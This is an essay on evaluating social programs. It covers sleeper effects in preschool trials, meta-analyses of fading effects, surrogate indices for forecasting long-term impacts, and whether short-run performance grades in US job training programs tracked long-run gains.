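Anderson's reanalysis supports part of the case for Perry, although it is often cited against the program. The girls' benefits survived a strict correction, and the strongest result was for Perry girls as teenagers. Their advantage was therefore visible before adulthood, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that stayed dormant for a decade.

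The result for boys is weaker evidence than it looks. In a group of 60 children, an effect must reach about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant, so Anderson could have missed a sizable benefit. The pattern also reversed in Boston, where boys gained most from preschool and girls gained little or nothing. Chance is a likely reason for this reversal, so the average for all children is a safer guide.

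Anderson's *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (2008) recommends that researchers state which family of tests they are considering and either combine their measures or report corrected results alongside the uncorrected ones. This matters for Perry because, as Hart and colleagues note, analyses of the program have used samples of anywhere from 60 to 120 people, treated boys and girls differently, and examined different outcomes. A researcher who pairs the IQ scores with the arrest records finds an effect that vanished and returned, while one who averages all the outcomes finds a modest effect that shrank and then held steady.

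In HuffPost's *Little Sleepers*, the education researcher Robert Slavin writes that sleeper effects are so rare in education research that many early childhood researchers question whether Perry's long-term results are valid. He asks how a program can have long-term effects if it has no short-term effects along the way.

Slavin does describe one result that looks like a sleeper effect. In a 2009 study, Mark Lipsey and Dale Farran randomly assigned Head Start classes in rural Tennessee to different curricula. At the end of preschool, children taught with a literacy curriculum called Bright Beginnings were 0.21 SD ahead in literacy, but the difference was not statistically significant. In third grade they were ahead in reading by a statistically significant 0.27 SD.

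Slavin thinks the most likely explanation is that four-year-olds are hard to test, so the first measurement was less reliable. That seems right, and it means this was hardly a sleeper effect, because the effect was about the same size both times and only its statistical significance changed.

### The average path of 29 programs

Hart and colleagues tried to get around selective emphasis by collecting every result they could find. From 94 reports on 29 programs, ranging from nurse visits during pregnancy to drug-prevention courses in middle school, they extracted 179 posttest effects and 497 adult effects. Some of these were effects that the original researchers had never highlighted, which the team had to calculate from tables of averages. Where a report gave results only for subgroups, such as boys and girls, the team combined these into an overall effect.

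The table shows the average effects in SD.

| Method | Program end | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged by outcome | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Averaged by program | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Averaged by program, all programs weighted equally | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The first row pools all the individual results. For the second, Hart and colleagues averaged each program's results into one number before pooling the programs. The adult effect is almost three times as large in the first row as in the second. For college enrollment, that would be the difference between an effect of six or seven percentage points and one of about two.

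Most of this gap comes from how much weight the large trials get. Both calculations give more weight to precise estimates, but less so when the true effects seem to differ from study to study. In the calculation by outcome, they did seem to differ, so small trials counted for nearly as much as large ones. In the calculation by program, the adult effects varied no more than chance would produce, so the most precise trials dominated. Several of these, including Project STAR and a national study of charter middle schools, had average effects close to zero. The third row confirms this explanation, because the adult average goes back up to 0.11 SD when every program counts equally.

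The 0.11 SD describes the typical study in a collection that includes many small studies and some very intensive programs. The 0.04 SD is closer to what a government should expect from a large program. If small trials do better because they give each child more attention, both figures may be accurate for their own kind of program. But if researchers are selectively publishing small trials that found large effects by chance, the lower figure is the better guide for small programs too.

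No row shows an effect that falls and then rises again in adulthood. The middle columns are less reliable, since only 18 programs had results at six to twelve months and 13 at one to two years. Among 13 programs that measured at least one skill the same way at posttest and follow-up, the average effect went from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.08 SD and then to 0.10 SD in adulthood. The small rise at the end is far too uncertain to count as a rebound.

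Supporters of Perry could object that averaging all outcomes hides the ones that matter. A program that kept people out of prison but had no effect on a dozen questionnaires would have a small average effect. The average effects on crime and employment were both 0.18 SD, larger than the overall average, but they came from only five and eight studies respectively, and neither was statistically significant. Hart and colleagues' results therefore show that late benefits are not the general pattern, though they don't rule them out in particular areas of life.

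### How a steady effect can look like a sleeper

A program's effect can appear to rebound when it hasn't. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical program whose effect on test scores fades from 0.20 SD to a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD. College enrollment later rises by a statistically significant three percentage points, or 0.05 SD.

Whether we can tell that the effect came back depends on the margins of error. For 0.05 SD to be statistically significant, its margin of error must be smaller than 0.05 SD. If the test-score estimate of 0.02 SD had about the same margin, the 0.03 SD gap between the two estimates would have a margin of about 0.07 SD. With that much uncertainty, we can't tell whether the effect returned or settled at around 0.04 SD and stayed there.

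Even this example assumes too much precision. A trial would need roughly 6,000 children to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, and only one of the 29 programs had that many. In a smaller study, an adult effect that reaches significance is likely to be an overestimate, which exaggerates the contrast with the faded test scores.

This explanation works best for small late effects. It can't fully account for the Boston results, where the best estimates for test scores were close to zero but college enrollment rose by five to eight percentage points. It also concerns only the size of the effect, so it fits any of the explanations for why a small effect lasts.

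### From posttest to adulthood

If early skill gains cause the adult benefits, programs with larger posttest effects should have larger adult effects. Hart and colleagues fitted a line through the 29 programs' averages:

adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × posttest effect

If one program's posttest effect is 0.10 SD larger than another's, its predicted adult effect is therefore only about 0.01 SD larger. The p-value is .30, so a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 30% of the time even if posttest and adult effects were unrelated.

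The slope also depends heavily on two programs. Perry had the largest average effects at both posttest and adulthood, so it raises the upper end of the line. Without Perry, the slope is 0.04. Higher Achievement, an after-school and summer program that prepares motivated pupils to apply to competitive high schools, lowers the slope, which is 0.21 without it. Dropping any of the other studies made little difference.

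The constant in the equation is the predicted adult effect of a program whose posttest effect was zero, so it is the closest thing in these data to a direct test of the strict sleeper effect. At 0.03 SD, it makes up about three-quarters of the average adult effect, so most of the benefit seems to come from something the posttests missed. But the constant is not quite significant (p = .09), and random error in the posttest results would inflate it by flattening the line, even if the skills the tests were meant to measure produced the whole adult effect.

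The relationship was stronger for some outcomes and at later measurements. For high school completion, which 12 programs had measured, the slope was 0.36. Effects measured one to two years after the program predicted adult effects almost one for one, with a slope of 0.94. We would expect this if effects settle at a low level and stay there, but the estimate comes from only 13 programs. When Hart and colleagues kept only skills measured the same way each time, eight programs remained, and the slope of 0.71 was not statistically significant.

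This seems to conflict with Perry, Project STAR and Boston, where tests in the middle of childhood gave almost no sign of later benefits. Two differences may explain this. Hart and colleagues used follow-ups from within two years of a program's end, and they averaged all the skills that a study had measured, whereas people misjudged those programs mainly from test scores or IQ. A broad set of measures taken after the initial fade-out might be a better guide to later benefits than either the posttest or a third-grade test, and the idea is worth testing properly.

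### Could selective reporting explain the adult effects?

All these averages would be too high if researchers had left out disappointing results. Hart and colleagues looked for a cluster of results just past the threshold for significance, a common sign that researchers have adjusted their analyses to reach it, and found none. They then used several methods to estimate what the average for each outcome would be without selective reporting.

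| Estimate (SD) | Program end | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Correction for small studies | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Assumed publication rates | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Estimated publication rates, two cutoffs | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimated publication rates, nine cutoffs | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

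The correction for small studies weakens the evidence for adult effects the most. Less precise studies reported larger adult effects, as would happen if small studies were published only when their results were good. The correction extends this trend to a hypothetical, perfectly precise study, and the adult effect nearly disappears. However, this method is known to underestimate real effects, and it doesn't distinguish small studies with lucky results from studies of small, intensive programs that worked.

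The other corrections adjust for how likely researchers are to report a result, given its statistical significance. In one version, Hart and colleagues assumed that researchers report all of the strongest results but only half of the weakest, which left the adult effect unchanged. In the other two versions, they estimated the reporting rates from the data, and the adult effect was 0.15 SD with two significance cutoffs and 0.06 SD with nine.

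With two cutoffs, the estimates show the classic sleeper pattern, falling from 0.22 SD to almost nothing and then rising to 0.15 SD. The correction for small studies favors skeptics, but neither result is enough on its own to settle whether sleeper effects are real, because reasonable methods give adult effects from 0.01 to 0.15 SD with wide margins of error. Hart and colleagues reasonably conclude that their sample shows no egregious selective reporting, but the corrections are too inconsistent to establish how large the true adult effect is.

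### Which claims survive?

A program can still benefit participants as adults after its effects on test scores fade. Late benefits appeared in studies large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, including Boston's lottery and Project STAR, and Anderson's correction did not remove the benefits for girls in the early preschool experiments. An official should not conclude that a program failed just because it had no effect on a third-grade test.

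Assuming that a program whose effects fade will produce later benefits would be a worse mistake. The average adult effect is small, and after some corrections it is close to zero. Advocates who cite Perry to defend an ordinary program with no measurable effects expect it to match Perry's exceptional results.

The strict sleeper effect, in which a program does nothing at first and helps years later, has not been proven for social and educational programs. The Boston preschool study comes closest to showing one, but it has no scores from the preschool year, so we can't tell whether the program had an effect at first. Perry is a poor example of even the looser kind, because its effects on achievement tests remained sizable through childhood and adolescence, as Education Next points out.

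No explanation for late benefits is clearly the best supported. The idea that one lasting noncognitive skill produces them has the least support, because gains in the skills researchers have measured usually fade. Access to new opportunities probably matters in some programs, and small effects across many skills are consistent with the average results, but both explanations are flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. For now, an evaluator who wants early signs of a late benefit has more reason to measure many outcomes, including school placements and behavior, than to search for a single skill that predicts it.

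## Can short-term measures be combined to predict long-term effects?

If one preschool raises reading scores and another improves behavior, an official choosing between them needs to know how much each gain will improve children's later lives, and usually has to guess. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate this. It uses several short-term outcomes, called surrogates, to predict the long-term outcome, and treats a program's effect on that prediction as an estimate of its long-term effect.

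The method has sometimes worked well when the surrogates were early values of the outcome itself, such as early employment used to predict later employment. The case for using test scores to predict adult earnings is much weaker.

### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. The experimental sample comes from a trial of the new program that is too recent to have long-term results. The observational sample consists of other people, usually from an earlier period, whose short-term and long-term outcomes are both on record.

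| Sample | Program or comparison group | Short-term outcomes | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Observational | Unknown | Known | Known |

Researchers use the observational sample to fit an equation that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. They then apply the equation to everyone in the trial. The estimated long-term effect is the program group's average prediction minus the comparison group's.

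Suppose the surrogates are reading and mathematics scores at age eight, and the long-term outcome is yearly earnings at 30. The simplest equation is linear:

predicted earnings = a + b × reading + c × mathematics

Both groups have the same constant, a, so it disappears when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

estimated effect on earnings = b × effect on reading + c × effect on mathematics

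In an invented example, people in the observational sample earn $2,000 more a year for each extra SD in reading and $3,000 more for each extra SD in mathematics, with the other score held constant. The new program raises reading by 0.20 SD and mathematics by 0.10 SD. Its estimated effect on earnings is 0.20 × $2,000 + 0.10 × $3,000, or $700 a year.

Now suppose the program also raises children's persistence by 0.15 SD, but nobody measured persistence. Each SD of persistence adds $4,000 to earnings, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume persistence is unrelated to test scores in the observational sample. The true effect is then $700 + $600, or $1,300, and the index misses almost half of it. If the program instead lowered persistence by 0.20 SD, it would reduce children's earnings by $100 a year, but the index would still predict a gain of $700.

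### What has to be true

The method rests on three assumptions. In the notation below, W shows whether a person was in the program group, S is the set of surrogates, Y is the long-term outcome and X is the person's characteristics before the program. P is the sample, either experimental (E) or observational (O). The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and the conditions after the vertical bar are held fixed.

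**Unconfounded assignment:** W ⟂ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's long-term outcomes with and without the program, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding short-term outcomes. Among trial participants with the same background, who gets the program must not depend on how they would fare with or without it. Assigning the program by lottery ensures this.

**Surrogacy:** W ⟂ Y | S, X, P = E

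Combining short-term measures to predict long-term effects assumes that, once we know a participant's short-term outcomes and background, knowing which group they were in would not improve our prediction of their long-term outcome. The persistence example breaks this assumption, because program children would earn more than comparison children with the same scores.

Surrogacy can fail even if the program works only through test scores. Two children can have the same score when only one of them needed the program to reach it. That child may have less help at home, which will also matter later, so their prospects may differ.

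**Comparability:** P ⟂ Y | S, X

People with the same short-term outcomes and background must have the same long-term prospects in both samples. This condition would fail if employers now paid more for mathematical skill than they did when people in the observational sample started work.

Unconfounded assignment lets us estimate the program's effect on the surrogates, surrogacy lets us use one equation for both groups, and comparability lets us estimate that equation from a different sample of people. We can't use the two samples to test these assumptions, because neither contains both the program assignment and the long-term outcome.

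Using more surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the seller's website would reveal some of the difference between the two kinds of advertisement. Using several tests could similarly help when a program prepares children for one of them.

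In *Forecasting Long-Term Effects of Investments in Children and Youth*, the economist Jesse Rothstein argues that a surrogate index requires even more than mediation analysis, where it is already hard to establish how much a childhood skill affects adult life. The index requires knowing that effect for every surrogate, and the surrogates must also capture the program's whole effect. Children from wealthy families tend to have higher test scores and higher adult incomes, partly for reasons unrelated to what the tests measure. An index that does not fully adjust for this will favor programs that make children resemble wealthy children. Rothstein would rather estimate the value of each skill from other experiments, such as tutoring trials for cognitive skills.

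### The GAIN test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a program whose long-term results were already known. California's GAIN program helped welfare recipients find work, and a randomized trial of it began in the late 1980s. In Riverside, the trial had 4,405 people in the program group and 1,040 in the comparison group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the program group's average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

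The researchers hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them. Their observational sample was 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the program. They predicted nine-year employment from background characteristics and early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments, then applied the equation to Riverside.

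| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

GAIN's effect faded, so an official who expected it to stay at its level in the first six quarters would have forecast almost twice the true effect. The index used data from the same six quarters and came within half a point of the true effect. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual $249.

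The standard error of the index's employment estimate, a measure of uncertainty from chance, was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate, because the index leaves out later ups and downs in people's working lives that are unrelated to the program. A trial would need more than twice as many participants to reach the same precision directly.

Predicting the nine-year average from the first six quarters was easier than it sounds, because the average includes those quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The result is still impressive for the other 30 quarters, where the published figures imply a forecast of about 5.0 points and an actual effect of about 5.3.

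The researchers also already had the nine-year results when they singled out six quarters. After four quarters, the forecast was only 4.7 points, and an evaluator without those results could not have known that this was too low. But from the fifth quarter on, the paper's forecasts stayed between 5.5 and 6.5 points for years, so the exact number of quarters mattered little once there were at least five.

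Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions against the actual nine-year results. Surrogacy held up well with six quarters of data, since program and comparison participants with the same early records had nearly the same nine-year employment. Comparability did not hold up well, because among people with the same early records, employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than elsewhere.

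That gap need not make the forecast wrong, because a shortfall that is the same for both groups cancels out when we subtract one group's result from the other's. It would be worse if an early job led to lasting work more often in Los Angeles than in Riverside. The test checks for an overall gap between the samples, so it could easily miss that difference.

The forecast's precision depends heavily on the assumptions. If we drop the surrogacy assumption and keep the other two, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

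### Why early jobs predict better than early test scores

In GAIN, the main surrogate was an early measure of the outcome itself, employment. Six quarters of records show whether people found work and kept it, and both matter for later employment. A test score at age eight, by contrast, measures something different from earnings at age 30.

Gains from a program may also fade faster than ordinary differences between children. In an observational sample, a kindergartner with high scores often has well-educated parents and will probably still be ahead in third grade. A child who is ahead because of a preschool program may lose about half of that lead within a year. An equation based on kindergarten scores would predict the same earnings for both, so it would overestimate the program's effect unless the program also helps in some other way.

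Waiting for later scores can instead lead evaluators to underestimate a program's benefit. In the Boston lottery, a surrogate made from state test scores would have predicted almost no benefit, even though preschool raised college enrollment.

Even measures from early adulthood can leave most of the variation in later income unexplained. *The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) predicts later income from income at ages 25 to 29 and education at 29. Education was the best single predictor and explained 16.4% of the variation, while all the measures together explained 29.7%. Highly educated people may earn little in their late twenties and a lot in their late forties, so early pay can be misleading unless the prediction also accounts for education.

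Early employment is not always a good surrogate for later employment either. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) tested the method on a trial of Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the participants into an experimental and an observational sample, to guarantee that the two were comparable, and used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict outcomes in the fourth.

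The index predicted a gain of $7.05 a week, but the actual gain in the trial was $15.30. It predicted a gain of 0.8 percentage points in the share of weeks in work, but the actual gain was 2.9. These errors are large for a forecast only one year ahead, though both estimates have considerable random error. Hung and Chen tested surrogacy for earnings directly and rejected it only narrowly (p = .045).

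Hung and Chen point out that Job Corps participants spent time in training when they could have been working. The trainees' low early earnings were therefore partly an investment, though low early earnings are usually a bad sign. Riverside's program told people to take any job they could find, so early employment was a better guide to long-term effects there. Hung and Chen also developed a correction that uses background facts as clues to unmeasured ability. Its estimate, $16.43, was more accurate than the ordinary index's, but its standard error was more than twice as large.

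A surrogate index can also predict a lasting effect where there is none. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie imagines a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Some women would work anyway, some would never work, and some would work only while the subsidy lasts. Past records would show that women employed at 23 are usually still employed at 30, but those are mostly women who would work anyway. The index would therefore predict a lasting benefit from jobs that end with the subsidy. McKenzie recommends including data from after the payments stop.

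### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a much broader test using nine randomized trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The trials covered programs such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. In each trial, Bernard and colleagues fitted the prediction equation to the comparison group, used the index to estimate the program's later effects, and compared these estimates with the actual results.

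The average true effect was 0.105 SD, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05 SD, or nearly half. It underestimated larger effects by more. On the average trend across the nine trials, a true effect of 0.30 SD would produce an estimate of only 0.09 SD. The index's standard errors were about half the size of those from the actual long-term results, so its estimates were more precise, but they were usually too low.

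Combining many surrogates helped surprisingly little. The average bias was −0.049 SD with an ordinary regression on all the surrogates and −0.059 SD with the best one alone. More sophisticated prediction methods did no better.

Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programs worked. Deworming, for example, might improve children's social skills as well as their schooling. If both raise income and the survey covers only schooling, the estimate will be too low.

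They also blame the equations for pulling each person's predicted outcome toward the average, but this explanation is less convincing. Any prediction from incomplete information varies less than the real outcomes, and each group's average would still be right if surrogacy and comparability held. Poorly measured surrogates are a more likely cause, because random errors in a test make the skill it measures look less valuable than it is.

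An equation that predicted individual outcomes more accurately did not give a less biased estimate of the program's effect. Children's height might help predict their earnings, for example, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of a tutoring program that leaves height unchanged. So an official can't judge an index by how accurately it predicts who will do well.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a program's true effect, but this is risky for any single program. The bias varied by about 0.09 SD around its average of −0.05 SD, so if it follows a bell curve, the index would overestimate the effect almost three times in ten. Researchers also tend to run long follow-ups when they expect effects to last, and overestimates may be more common for programs whose effects fade.

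### Tests on online platforms

Companies that run websites can test the surrogate index far more often, because the long-term results they care about may be only a few months away. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used data from the first 14 days of Netflix experiments to predict average results over 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

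That figure overstates how well the index predicts, since about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant and a forecaster who always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days and none was significantly harmful. It would have approved 65% of all the beneficial changes. As in GAIN, the surrogates were early values of the outcome and counted toward the final average.

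*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome of interest, is often hard to improve on. This seems to conflict with GAIN, where that forecast was almost twice the true effect. But the experts mostly cared whether a surrogate led to the right decision, and in GAIN the simple forecast at least had the right sign. An official weighing a program's benefits against its cost also needs to know the size of the effect.

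The experts also warned that the index's narrow margins of error can create false confidence, because they account for chance but not for errors from wrong assumptions. In the Job Corps test, the index's 95% interval for weekly earnings ran from about zero to $14.30, which does not include the trial's estimate of $15.30.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate paradox occurs when a program improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the final outcome, yet makes that outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved on that evidence, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

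One cause is a harmful side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture, like the loss of persistence in the earlier example. The paradox can also arise without a side effect, if the program changes the surrogate for the wrong people. For example, a program might help 100 school leavers find jobs quickly.

| What they would do without an early job | People | Effect of an early job on yearly pay at 35 | People the program moves into early jobs |
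|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unemployed | 60 | +$3,000 | 0 |
| Complete a training course | 40 | −$2,000 | 20 |

Suppose an early job would raise later pay by an average of $1,000 across all 100 people, and this effect is estimated correctly from past records. The program raises early employment by 20 percentage points, so the index predicts an average gain of 0.20 × $1,000, or $200. But all 20 new workers gave up a course that would have led to higher pay. Each loses $2,000 a year, so average pay across the 100 falls by $400.

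*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Within each group, people with higher values of the surrogate tend to have better final outcomes.
- The program raises the chance of exceeding any given value of the surrogate, or at least does not lower it.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the program group's final outcomes are at least as good as the comparison group's.

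A short trial can check the second condition. The third fails in the job example because the program group's early workers include 20 people whom the job harmed. Checking the third condition requires final outcomes for both groups, which the evaluator lacks. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is no substitute, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also warns.

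On online platforms, effects seldom change sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers could not find one experiment where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In one exception, Facebook sent users only the more relevant notifications, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year, so a short experiment would have counted against a change that later succeeded.

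Reversals also seem uncommon in social programs, though an index that relied on early scores would probably have predicted the wrong direction for the effect of Tennessee's prekindergarten program. For most programs, a forecast is more likely to get the size of the effect wrong than its direction.

### Would a library of indices help?

Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy is open to question in any single study. They propose a public library that records, for each long-term outcome, the smallest set of surrogates that has matched the results of past experiments. If six quarters of employment and earnings data had predicted the long-term effects of many job programs, an evaluator could forecast a new program's effects after 18 months with some confidence.

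This is a good idea, because a record of accurate forecasts is a better reason to trust an index than a theory of how the program works. But each entry would have to cover a narrow type of program. GAIN and Job Corps both aimed to get disadvantaged people into work, yet early employment was a good guide to the long-term effects of only one of them. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class, and that it can become outdated. It can also stop working once people start trying to raise the surrogates themselves.

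A library that lists only successful matches would make the method look more reliable than it is. A researcher who tries many combinations of surrogates and follow-up periods will probably find one that fits by chance. The library should therefore include failures, and researchers should test each index, unchanged, on an experiment they did not use to choose it.

Entries for childhood programs would be the hardest to produce, because few trials have followed children into adulthood and those that have are old. Rothstein advises learning from experiments, which would avoid some of the bias in observational data. But Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has surrogates.

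Even with enough trials, chance differences between groups can distort comparisons of early and late effects. If the program group happens to include more able children than the control group, both its early and its late results will look better. A simple line fitted to many trials, like the one Hart and colleagues fitted to 29 programs, therefore reflects these chance differences as well as the real relationship. Larger trials reduce this problem, and there are statistical corrections for it.

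Shorter forecasts are more promising. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, mention a study that used this kind of method to estimate how free tuition affects college completion. Completion comes only a few years after enrollment, so researchers can soon check the forecast. Evaluators of preschool programs could similarly forecast high school graduation as well as adult earnings. If the graduation forecast was badly wrong, they would have good reason to distrust the earnings forecast, over a decade before they could check it directly.

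## What happens when people and agencies are graded on short-term results?

Governments pay agencies for quick results, and universities promote professors partly on their students' ratings. These arrangements are the closest human precedent for an AI system trained on early results, because the grade affects how people act. In the best-studied case, a US job training program, the results that earned training centers extra money had almost no detectable relationship to how much their clients gained in the long run. The evidence on teachers is more encouraging, at least for tests that teachers do not grade themselves.

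### How a job training program graded its centers

The US government ran its main training program for disadvantaged people under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) from 1982 to 1998. More than 600 local centers offered classroom training, subsidized jobs at private firms and help with job hunting.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes how the government graded these centers. The main measures were the share of participants who had a job and the average wage of those who did, either when they left the program or 13 weeks later. States could adjust each center's targets for the local economy and the kinds of people it served. A center that did well could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget. Staff could not take the money as bonuses, but centers valued it because they could spend it more freely than their ordinary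 funds.

Officials had good reasons to use early outcomes. Staff could collect them by telephone within months, while estimating a center's actual effect requires a comparison group and usually takes years. By then, the estimate does little to help a manager decide what to do next.

But these measures ignored what would have happened without the program. An experienced bookkeeper who finds a well-paid job after the program raises the center's average wage, even though she might have found the same job on her own. A mother who goes from welfare to a low-paid job lowers the average, but the program may have helped her much more.

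The measures also missed benefits that take time to appear. Some people go from a training program into further education, giving up earnings now to earn more later. A center that encouraged this would look worse at the 13-week check.

### Did good grades go with long-run gains?

An experiment made it possible to check this. In the late 1980s, researchers at 16 centers randomly assigned 20,601 accepted applicants to either the program or a comparison group that could not use it for 18 months.

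Even an experiment can't reveal how much any one person gained. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training center. For each group they estimated the program's effect from the experiment and calculated the average early outcome that a center would have reported. They then fitted a line:

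program's effect on the group = a + b × group's average early outcome

If good grades went with large gains, b would be clearly positive. The table shows b for the program's effect on total earnings over the first 18 and 30 months.

| Early outcome | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per extra $1 | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
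| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later, per extra $1 | −$4 | −$12 | +$7 | −$21 |
| Employment at exit, per extra 10 points | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| Employment 13 weeks later, per extra 10 points | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

The first entry means that when one group of women left the program with wages $1 an hour higher than another group's, the program had typically raised the higher-wage group's earnings by $578 less than the other group's. Seven of the eight figures for women are negative. The figures for men are mixed, and only the employment measures are positive over both periods.

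None of the 16 figures is statistically significant at the 5% level. Heckman and colleagues calculated another 16 for the program's effects on employment, and only one of those was significant, and it was negative. One significant result in 32 is about what chance would produce. The early outcomes usually explained less than 5% of the differences in effects between groups, and never more than about 12%.

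Heckman and colleagues conclude that the correlation was essentially zero, but their data alone are too noisy to establish that. Many of the estimated effects on group earnings have margins of error of thousands of dollars, so even a good early measure would have explained little of the variation in those estimates.

The conclusion is more convincing because four of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues found had similar results. In one, John Burghardt and Peter Schochet compared Job Corps centers ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centers ranked in the bottom third. The experimental estimates showed no systematic difference in how much the two groups of centers helped their trainees.

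The main exception was a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where better early outcomes went with larger effects on earnings. Its participants had similar backgrounds and all trained for the same occupation, so differences in their early outcomes were less likely to come from the mix of clients and services, which varied widely within JTPA.

### Which weakness mattered more?

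Time spent in the program does not seem to explain why the early measures predicted poorly. If they had failed only because trainees were in class instead of at work, they should have predicted effects over 30 months better than effects over 18 months, but they often did worse. Measuring outcomes 13 weeks after people left, instead of on the day they left, didn't generally improve the predictions either. Further education could still have contributed, since its benefits may take longer than 30 months to appear.

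The grades did not account for what clients would have earned without the program, which was probably a larger problem. Over 30 months, the program raised earnings by an estimated $3,624 among women receiving welfare when they applied, but lowered them by an estimated $947 among other women. Welfare recipients tend to earn less after training, so a center that recruited more of them would have helped its clients more and received a worse grade. The GAIN forecasts avoided this problem by using a comparison group.

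### The cost of choosing easy clients

Critics of JTPA worried most about "cream skimming", in which a center accepts people who will do well anyway and turns away those who need help. Heckman and colleagues found that this would have lowered total earnings only slightly.

They ranked the women in the program group and the comparison group by earnings and compared those at the same rank. This assumes the program does not change anyone's rank. For women in the bottom fifth, who earned nothing in either group, the gain over 18 months was zero. From there up to the 90th percentile, it was about $800 throughout. A center would therefore have produced about the same total gain by choosing women near the 80th percentile as by choosing women near the 40th.

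Comparing groups of applicants gives no clear answer either. The welfare result suggests that choosing easy clients was wasteful among women. The results for men suggest the opposite. Men who already had a job when they applied gained an estimated $2,839 over 18 months, while those who were not looking for work lost an estimated $2,194. These estimates are imprecise, and caseworkers had even less information about who would benefit. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the case against cream skimming must rest on fairness.

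Caseworkers also didn't always follow the incentive. At the center in Corpus Christi, Texas, they tended to accept applicants with poor earnings prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. But caseworkers did respond when the rules rewarded enrolling such applicants. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that caseworkers in a large federal training program enrolled more people from a particular group when the incentive to serve that group increased.

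### Can participants judge a program for themselves?

If employment figures are misleading, an agency could ask participants whether the program helped them. Participants in the JTPA experiment reported in a follow-up survey whether the program had helped them get a job or perform better at work. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2005), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared these answers with the experiment's estimates of how much different participants had gained in employment and earnings.

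They found little relationship between the two, but participants' answers varied with how much their earnings had changed since before the program, how they were doing in the job market and what kind of training they received. In a 2020 version of the paper, Smith and colleagues add that the answers were related to how intensive the services were.

Smith and colleagues suggest that people use these facts as shortcuts because it is hard to work out what would have happened without the program. Comparing earnings before and after training is especially tempting. People often apply for training soon after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and many would find work again without help. Someone whose earnings recover may credit the program with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

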